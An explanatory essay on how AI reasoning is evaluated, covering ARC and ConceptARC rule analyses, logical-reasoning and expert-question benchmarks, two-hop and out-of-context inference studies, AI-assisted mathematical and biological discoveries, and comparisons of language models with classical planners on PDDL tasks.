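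These results show that AI systems can solve such puzzles, including ones their developers haven't seen, but they show less about efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold. Chollet and colleagues report that software that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

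The amount of computation a system uses is also separate from the experience that Chollet's definition concerns. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. A leading language model solves far more, but only after training on a large share of the world's text. It isn't obvious which of the two is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

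### The ConceptARC study

A correct grid also doesn't show what rule the solver used. Beger and colleagues studied this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and others designed in 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, and same and different. Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, making 480 tasks.

The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They could write and run Python code in only some runs. Each model had one attempt per task and had to return an output grid and a rule in words. The human results came from an earlier study by Moskvichev's team, in which online participants saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers with an editing tool.

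The table gives the percentage of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

o3 did slightly better with text than people did with images, but it failed almost every task when given images. Python helped o3 with images, probably because it could use image-processing programs to read the grids, but made little difference with text. Some of the models' failures were formatting errors. Claude's score on text without Python would rise from 60.2% to 72.5% if the researchers accepted correct grids with stray brackets or commas.

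The models and people also found different concepts difficult. On counting tasks, o3 with text and Python got 80% right and people got 61%. On tasks that required removing stray cells and reproducing the rest of the picture, o3 got 47% and people got 89%. Counting tasks often have small answers, while cleaning up requires copying a large grid without error.

### What rules the solvers used

Beger and colleagues then sorted the written rules into three classes. A correct-intended rule explains the examples using the concept the designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule also explains all the examples, but through a different pattern. An incorrect rule doesn't explain them. Four researchers who classified the same sample of 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time.

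In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a column and keep the rest. One participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini, working from text, gave a more complicated rule, which was to list the shapes from smallest to largest, order shapes of equal size by colour code, and remove the first two.

Suppose an example has four shapes of equal size, which from top to bottom are blue (code 1), green (3), yellow (4) and red (2). Gemini's rule removes codes 1 and 2, so it correctly removes the top and bottom shapes. Now suppose the test grid has the same shapes in the order yellow, blue, red, green. The rule again removes blue and red, so it wrongly removes the middle two shapes. In the actual puzzle, Gemini's rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid for the test. The codes are arbitrary labels, and a person looking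 at the picture would have no reason to think of red as a higher number than blue.

An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead found the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by code and chose the second. This happened to give the correct answer, so someone who scored only the grid would have credited Claude with understanding the idea of a middle.

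The next table covers only tasks that the solver got right. The models had text input and Python, and the people had images.

| Solver | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

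About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is probably too low, because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too vague to classify. Leaving those out raises it to 9%. The human rate would match o3's only if almost all of them were also unintended or incorrect, which seems unlikely.

When o3 worked from text without Python and got the grid right, the rule it stated was intended in 68.4% of cases, unintended in 22.4% and incorrect in 9.2%. It got 77.1% of the grids right but stated the intended rule on only about 55% of all tasks, including the few where it stated that rule but produced the wrong grid. Accuracy therefore overstated how often o3 found the intended abstraction. One reason is that the digits in the text contain patterns unrelated to the picture, some of which lead to the right answer.

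With images and no Python, grid accuracy instead understated how often the model found the intended rule. The model stated that rule on about 30% of tasks but produced only 5.6% of the grids correctly. It often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, as other models did, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even with Python, o3 made visible perceptual errors in about half of the image tasks. Beger and colleagues note that in earlier studies of Raven-style puzzles, image-reading models also had more trouble with seeing than with reasoning.

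Accuracy on the text grids overstated how often models found the intended rule, more for some models than for others. With Python, Gemini got 60.4% of the grids right but stated the intended rule on only about 46% of tasks. Claude got 55% of the grids right and stated the intended rule on about 57% of tasks. The two rates were close for Claude only because it often found the right idea and then made a mistake in the grid, which offset the cases where it got the grid right without finding the intended rule.

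These results depend on whether the written rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. The rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct, but the model could still have arrived at the grid in another way. On a sample of 48 tasks, each model's rule stayed in the same class across three attempts only about 55% of the time, though the overall percentages were stable. The results therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than its method on any one puzzle.

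### Whether an unintended rule is still reasoning

Arguably, a solver who finds an unintended but valid rule has still reasoned well, since the examples don't specify a single rule and finding one that fits them all can take considerable ingenuity. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They do not call such rules incorrect, only different from the ones people tend to use. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they saw digits instead of pictures.

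The objection is correct that Gemini's sorting rule counts as reasoning, if reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the evidence supports. But Chollet designed the puzzles to test whether a solver can find a general idea that carries over to new cases, and the unintended rules did worse at this. The study's percentages imply that when o3, using text and Python, stated an intended rule, its grid was correct about 96% of the time, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended one.

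This comparison is partly circular, because the answer key assumes the intended rule. One could argue that the sorting rule's answer to the test grid was as justified as the official one. That argument is weaker for rules that use colour codes, as the sorting rule does, because the codes are arbitrary. Renumbering the colours would leave the picture the same but could change the sorting rule's answer. In a small additional test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", and GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about 79% to 65%, so some, but not most, of its success depended on the digits.

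Another test of the objection is whether a solver can use its rule for something else. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell added five exercises to each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. The model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, passed all five exercises on 21% to 58% of tasks, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores on the ordinary puzzles.

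Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five exercises, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and a model with an unusual but valid rule could lose marks for judging pairs by it. The more telling result is that models frequently contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it. An unusual choice of rule doesn't explain this, because a solver who had really adopted any rule would be expected to apply it consistently.

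## Tests of analysis and of combining knowledge

Unlike grid puzzles, many exam questions do not include everything needed to find the answer. They require students to take apart an argument or combine facts from separate lessons. Teachers often call these skills analysis and synthesis. They are the fourth and fifth of six levels in Bloom's 1956 taxonomy: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A 2001 revision renamed the levels as verbs, replaced synthesis with "create" and moved it to the top, above "evaluate".

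### Whether a score can identify the level

The potato blight of the 1840s struck both Ireland and the Scottish Highlands, but far more people died in Ireland. An examiner who asks why wants to test analysis. One student may work out an answer by comparing landholding, famine relief and other sources of food in the two places. Another may repeat an explanation from last week's lecture. If they write the same paragraph, they get the same mark, although only the first student has analysed anything. Whether a question tests analysis or recall therefore depends partly on what the student already knows.

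A teacher can allow for this by asking about something the class hasn't covered, but researchers who test a language model rarely know what was in its training data. The levels are also imprecise. A 2020 study found that educational institutions disagreed about which verbs belonged to which level, so a question that begins "explain" or "compare" could count as comprehension at one college and analysis at another.

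Language models can pass difficult questions and still fail simple ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the levels form a strict ladder. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, so they are better evidence of how models see than of how they understand. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, so the failure rate doesn't apply to easy questions in general.

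### Taking an argument apart

Law and business schools have long used a type of question that comes close to Bloom's idea of analysis. For example, a city official might argue that cycle lanes have made Elm Street safer because accidents there have fallen by 20% since the city painted them. Test-takers then choose which of four statements would most weaken the argument. The best choice is that a bridge closure halved the traffic on Elm Street over the same period.

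To see why, the reader has to separate the evidence from the conclusion and notice the unstated assumption that traffic stayed about the same. With half the traffic and 80% as many accidents, the risk per vehicle has risen by 60%. The reader also needs everyday knowledge that isn't in the passage, such as that fewer vehicles usually means fewer accidents.

*ReClor* (2020) introduced 6,138 problems of this kind, each with a passage, a question and four options. They come from standardized tests such as the LSAT and GMAT, which American law and business schools use for admissions. A similar set, LogiQA, has 8,678 questions that experts translated into English from China's civil service examinations, according to *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2021). For some ReClor problems, a program can find the right option without seeing the passage or the question, according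 to *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021). ReClor's designers put these in an "easy" part of the test set and the rest in a "hard" part.

The finding that GPT-3.5 did better when told to avoid logic comes from tests on these two collections. In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to the prompt: "Please try your best to answer correctly without performing any logical reasoning." Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA2, an updated version of LogiQA. With test sets of 1,000 and 1,470 questions, increases this small could be chance. The researchers also rotated the four options through every position and calculated a stricter score, which gives credit only if the model is right each time. On LogiQA2 that score rose from 15.9% to 20.7%, which is hard to attribute to chance.

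The cause of the increase is less clear. The added sentence also told the model to try its best, which may have helped. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction cannot fully switch off a model's logical reasoning, so GPT-3.5 may still have used logic. Even so, the result shows that the scores were a poor guide to how much logic it used.

Chung and colleagues built their own test to depend more on logic. They started with formulas that a program can check, then replaced the letters with unrelated everyday sentences, so that, for example, a man playing the guitar implies that a museum is shut. Common sense doesn't help with such passages, and telling GPT-3.5 to avoid logic lowered its accuracy from 32.2% to 28.6%. Four graduate students who had passed a screening test in symbolic logic averaged 86.7% on 60 of the questions. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, scored 51.3%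 on a small subset. The other models scored below 36%, and guessing would give 25%.

This is arguably a worse test of analysis, though a better test of deduction. One of its question types asks for a missing premise, as the Elm Street question in effect does, but the solver finds it by formal rules, without having to consider anything like how traffic affects accidents. Real arguments depend on background knowledge, so a test that removes it no longer measures how well someone analyses them. But when a test includes background knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a good score came from analysis or from knowing the subject.

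### Expert questions

This difficulty is greater in tests at the limits of expert knowledge. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created with contributions from specialists in many fields. The version published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that it was made because models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests, which left little room to measure progress.

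*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) now has 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Contributors first submitted each question to leading language models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, which experts then reviewed. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which introduces a different reasoning test, notes that the question writers also tried to make the questions hard to answer with a simple internet search.

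When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. By February 2026 the top score on the public leaderboard was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Two features of the test make the increase hard to interpret. The first is that it left out any question the models of 2024 could answer, so those models were bound to score badly, and 8% does not estimate how they would do on expert questions in general. A physics test shows how large this effect can be. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, took a set of 70 research-level physics questions called CritPt and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it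 also solved the 30 easier ones, its score on the full set would be about 84%.

The other feature is the use of tools, since a model that can search the web may look up a fact that an earlier model had to remember. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes using models with web search to find and remove questions that were too easy to look up. But those models were weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models may find answers they missed. Neither feature could plausibly account for most of the rise from 8% to 74%, so current models answer expert questions far better than the models of early 2025 did.

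It remains unclear how much of the improvement comes from better analysis. One of the exam's sample questions asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, which requires knowing the vocabulary of an ancient language and working out how the words fit together. Suppose one model knows the necessary facts for 90% of such questions and reasons correctly on 60% of those. It will score 54%. A second model that knows the facts for 60% and reasons correctly on 90% of those will get the same score, although it is much better at analysis.

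A newer version of the exam partly separates the two. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains, models answer in their own words and without tools, and another language model checks each answer against the key. The October 2026 results for two leading models were:

| Model | Reasoning questions | Knowledge questions | Overall |
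|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The two models tied on reasoning, so Claude Opus 5.5's slightly higher overall score comes entirely from knowledge. The eight-point gap on knowledge is somewhat larger than chance would normally produce with 500 questions.

The labels describe the questions, however, and a "reasoning" question in organic chemistry still requires knowledge of chemistry. Nobody has established that the two halves are equally hard, so the scores don't show that these models are better at reasoning than at remembering. The makers could have reversed the pattern by choosing more obscure facts for one half or longer derivations for the other. The comparison between models is sounder because both answered the same questions.

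Phan and colleagues stated in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a system can do research on its own. Researchers also have to decide which questions to ask and which facts to combine, whereas in an exam the questions are already chosen and usually contain strong hints about which facts to combine.

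### Two facts learned separately

The simplest test of synthesis requires a subject to combine two facts learned on different occasions. Suppose someone hears on Monday that Russ is married to Hay, and on Thursday that Hay was born in a city called Showing. A friend then asks where Russ's spouse was born. The answer, Showing, requires both facts, and the name that links them, Hay, does not appear in the question. Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it takes two steps, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

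Real people and places are poorly suited to this test, because a model that can say where a famous singer's wife was born may have read the answer in a single sentence. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore invented 693 couples, including Russ and Hay, and trained four language models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3 8B, on facts about them. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included two-hop questions with their answers, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. The researchers then asked the models two-hop questions about the other 243 couples.

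The models could recall the individual facts, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even after hundreds of examples of how to combine such facts.

In further experiments, however, Llama 3 sometimes combined two facts without written steps. It did so when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, and when only one of them was new. To test the last case, the researchers taught it, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in its original training. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the older fact only about 65% of the time, so a rough estimate is that it combined the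 two facts in nearly a third of the cases where it knew both.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures come from how the model was trained. It learned to produce "Hay" as the answer to a question about Russ, which may not prepare it to use "Hay" to find another fact. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the name becomes part of the text the model reads. They call this speculation, and it does not explain why the model could combine a new fact with an old one.

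The study shows the risk of drawing general conclusions from one experimental design. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would have reported that language models cannot combine facts without writing out the steps, and one who tested only famous people might have reported that they do it easily. Both would have been wrong about the models tested. Even these older models usually answered correctly when they could write out the steps, so two-hop questions can reveal little about current models unless the tester forbids written reasoning.

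### Inferring what no document states

Some conclusions require many pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". A statement that it is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, for example, would place it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city usually leaves two possible points, and a third distance shows which is right, in this case Paris.

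To make the problem hard, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not pick a near neighbour, and added small errors to the distances so that the figures would not match any in the original training data. They gave the model about 5,000 statements for each of five mystery cities, none of which included a country, a food or a question about the city's identity. They then asked what country City 50337 was in and what people commonly ate there, and the model had to answer without written reasoning. It did consistently better than a baseline that measured how often it would give the right answer to the same kind of question about a different city.

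In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, and stated the rule for a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs alone. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted. But success was unreliable, and on the function task GPT-3.5 never learned some of the rules. GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the training statements in its prompt instead of being trained on them. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the model made the inference during training rather than when it was asked the question.

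This seems to conflict with the results of Balesni and colleagues, whose models could not combine even two new facts without writing out the steps. The difference may lie in what the training rewarded. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps a model predict thousands of distances more accurately, so training pushes it towards that conclusion. But linking Russ to Showing does not help a model predict the facts about Russ and Hay. Once the model has identified City 50337 as Paris, answering a question about local food requires combining one new fact with one old one, which Llama 3 could also do.

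*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes the Paris result as induction and places it alongside a finding that models can describe behaviour they learned from examples, even though no example described it. These studies show that models can combine scattered evidence during training into a conclusion that no one wrote down. They used obsolete models and small, artificial sets of facts, so they are a poor guide to how often current models do this with ordinary text.

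### Long documents and research literature

At work, the difficulty is usually finding what matters in a long report or a folder of files and fitting it together, rather than combining exactly two facts. Two tests that Artificial Analysis used in October 2026 come closer to this. In one, GDP.pdf, a model reads a long document and writes a free-form answer. The test has 100 tasks from ten fields, and each model attempts each task five times. Another language model grades each answer against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement.

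The highest-scoring model, Muse Wonder Full, passed 33% of the time. An answer had to meet every requirement to pass, so one that failed may still have met most of them, such as nine out of ten. All-or-nothing scoring suits a tax filing, where one omission can spoil the whole. The average share of requirements met would be more informative for a summary that a colleague will check and add to.

The other test, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks in which a model produces files, as an office worker might. Its final score is based on comparing pairs of submissions and combines success at the task, quality of analysis and quality of presentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, above models that did better on HLE-Diamond. Practical synthesis may differ from answering expert questions, or the model may present its work well, and the combined score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

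Reviews of scientific literature are harder to grade, because the writer also chooses the sources and there may be many good answers. Suppose the question is whether eating less salt lowers blood pressure in healthy people. A rubric might give credit for stating the size of the average effect, for explaining why short and long trials disagree, and for citing studies that support each claim. Explaining the disagreement comes closest to synthesis, since a writer could meet the other two requirements by summarizing one paper after another.

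Graders also have to apply such a rubric consistently, and simple percentages exaggerate how well they do. If two graders each approve 80% of the items, they will agree on 68% of them by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Researchers therefore often report a corrected figure, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these graders agreed on 84% of the items, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The same calculation can compare a language model grader's marks with an expert's.

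Even with perfect agreement, a rubric would be a limited test of synthesis, because its writer can list only the connections they already know about. A review that makes a true and important connection nobody had noticed would earn nothing extra for it, and might lose marks for leaving out something more conventional.

### Discoveries as evidence

Asking a system for a new discovery avoids that problem, because no answer key exists yet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind. As The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

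The idea is attractive as a test of synthesis because much of the material was already in print. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had a geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's predictions. If a system's training data really stopped in 1911, it could not put these together by repeating Einstein's result. That cutoff is hard to guarantee, because old books survive in later editions with new introductions and notes, and digital libraries sometimes record the wrong date. The testers could also give away the central idea through their choice of question, for example by asking whether matter might curve space and time.

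A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model today, so a system might fail for lack of training data. The same method would work for any discovery with a known date, not just general relativity. A series of tests on smaller discoveries would provide better evidence than a single test that almost every physicist of 1911 would also have failed.

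Systems can also be tested on problems that are still open, which does not require recreating the past, and in 2026 AI systems solved several. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

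By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move each point in a space to another point. It held that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials can reverse the movement. A counterexample is a set of formulas that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), observed that the one found with Fable is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

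Neither system could have remembered a published answer, because there was none. The published literature presented the conjectures as plausible, so if anything it would have led both systems toward the opposite conclusion. These results are therefore much stronger evidence than a high exam score that AI systems can reach conclusions beyond their training data. Even if the systems only recombined known techniques, combining them to reach an unknown result is synthesis, and mathematicians get credit for doing the same.

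A discovery is weaker evidence of a system's reliability. A method that works once in a thousand attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts, and the failures usually go unreported. Mathematics is particularly suited to making many attempts, because people or programs can check each candidate and discard the bad ones. Tao's remark about brute force rules out a blind search for the Jacobian counterexample, but it leaves open how many promising but wrong ideas came first and how much a person did to choose the problem and steer the work.

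A dispute about biology raised both questions and a third. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

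If information from those conversations had reached the agents, the discovery would have been partly recall, even though nobody had published it. Anthropic denied that this was possible, saying that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Two groups searching the same public databases can also make the same discovery independently, as scientists often have.

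The agents ran for a combined total of nearly 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous work. That does not make the result less useful, but a system that examines an enormous number of sequences may need less insight for each one than a biologist who can examine only a few. As of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, so there was no quick check like the one that settled the Jacobian conjecture. To judge how much of the discovery was Claude's own synthesis, outsiders would need the instructions that people gave the agents, the candidates that the agents rejected and a record of who chose among the rest.

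## Tests of planning

A program can check a formal plan in moments, whereas experts can take months to judge a discovery. Researchers gave planning tests to people and search programs long before language models existed, so the models can be compared with many earlier results.

### A plan for three blocks

A formal planning task consists of objects, an initial state, actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end.

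The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another block. It holds one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top of it.

Suppose that block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

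| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | B is on C; A is on the table |
| Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

The order matters. A solver who starts with the first half of the goal will move C out of the way and stack A on B, but will then have to take A off again before putting B on C. The resulting plan is valid, but at ten actions it is not the shortest.

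### PDDL and plan checkers

Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file defines the kinds of fact and action that exist, and another gives the objects, initial state and goal of a particular task. In PDDL, the action of stacking one block on another looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
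  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To put block x on block y, the hand must be holding x, and y must be clear, meaning nothing is on it. Afterwards x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear.

A standard plan checker such as VAL starts from the initial state and applies the plan's actions one by one. It rejects the plan if an action's precondition fails or if the goal is false at the end. It needs no answer key, so it accepts any valid plan, even an unusual one.

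Some tests accept any valid plan, while others require a shortest plan, which can be much harder to find. In Blocksworld, a solver can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This takes unnecessary moves when part of a tower is already correct. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large task.

### The Tower of London

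Psychologists use a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, to study planning in people. Three coloured beads sit on three pegs, which can hold up to one, two and three beads. The participant has to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Clinicians use the test to assess people with Parkinson's disease, stroke or mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that is less severe than dementia. They take failures and extra moves as signs of difficulty in planning.

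But a solver can sometimes reach the target without planning ahead. In *No Plan, Yet Human*, Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026) tested AICON, a program originally developed to control robots. At each step, it chooses the move that most directly brings a bead to its place or removes an obstacle, without ever looking ahead. The researchers ranked 24 problems by their difficulty for AICON and compared this with their difficulty for 155 healthy people and 140 patients. They did the same with breadth-first search, a simple planning method that examines every one-move sequence, then every two-move sequence, and so on.

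AICON's ranking matched that of people with Parkinson's disease or stroke significantly better than the search method's did. For healthy people, the search method did at least as well as AICON. Migacev and colleagues conclude that people with impaired planning rely more on reacting to what is in front of them.

This is plausible, but earlier research, which they cite, found that breadth-first search is a poor model of how even healthy people plan, and that programs that adjust how far they look ahead are better models. The patients may therefore have been looking a move or two ahead rather than not at all.

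### The early verdict on language models

Language models did poorly on the first systematic tests of planning. In 2022 and 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues developed PlanBench, a set of tests based on Blocksworld and similar tasks. Valmeekam's group argued that models could not work out how actions change a state and were instead retrieving something close to a plan they had seen, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026). Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that models can't plan by themselves but can help by proposing ideas for other programs to check.

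The first reasoning models did somewhat better. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 10% to 12% of the tasks alone and about 43% with an external planning program. Results like these justified the verdict for the models of the time, but couldn't show that it would hold for later ones.

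### Language models against classical planners

This conclusion no longer holds for later models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) compared seven language models with three classical planners, which are programs that search for plans systematically. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains (types of task) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

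The models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. VAL checked the models' plans, and any valid plan counted.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved 0, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The table also shows results for an "obfuscated" version of the tasks, in which the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings.

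| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
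| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. Gemini was ahead in four of them and Scorpion Maidu in the other four, often by a wide margin. The planners also have different strengths, so running all three on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best planner scores in each domain. The planners typically finish within seconds on an ordinary processor, while the language models need large clusters of specialized chips.

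The result is therefore weak evidence that Gemini plans better than the best classical programs, but strong evidence that language models can plan. The tasks were new, and some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for operating a lift. A model could hardly have retrieved such a plan from its training data, because it has to fit the passengers and floors of one particular task.

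### How much the names help

Obfuscation replaces the names in a planning task with random strings to test whether a model relies on the meanings of words. A model that reads "unstack" and "table" can draw on what it has learned about blocks, which it can't do with random strings. The task's logical structure stays the same, so changing the names in a plan for one version gives a plan for the other. Classical planners do equally well on both versions because they don't use the meanings of names.

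Every model that solved any ordinary tasks solved fewer obfuscated ones, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 ordinary tasks and 231 obfuscated ones, a drop of 6%. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer after obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, and GPT-4.1 solved none. Small differences within a domain mean little, because each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved four more Transport tasks after obfuscation.

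Obfuscation doesn't always hide which puzzle a task comes from. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it often recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never identified the other four domains. When it recognized a puzzle, it might have used methods it had learned for that puzzle.

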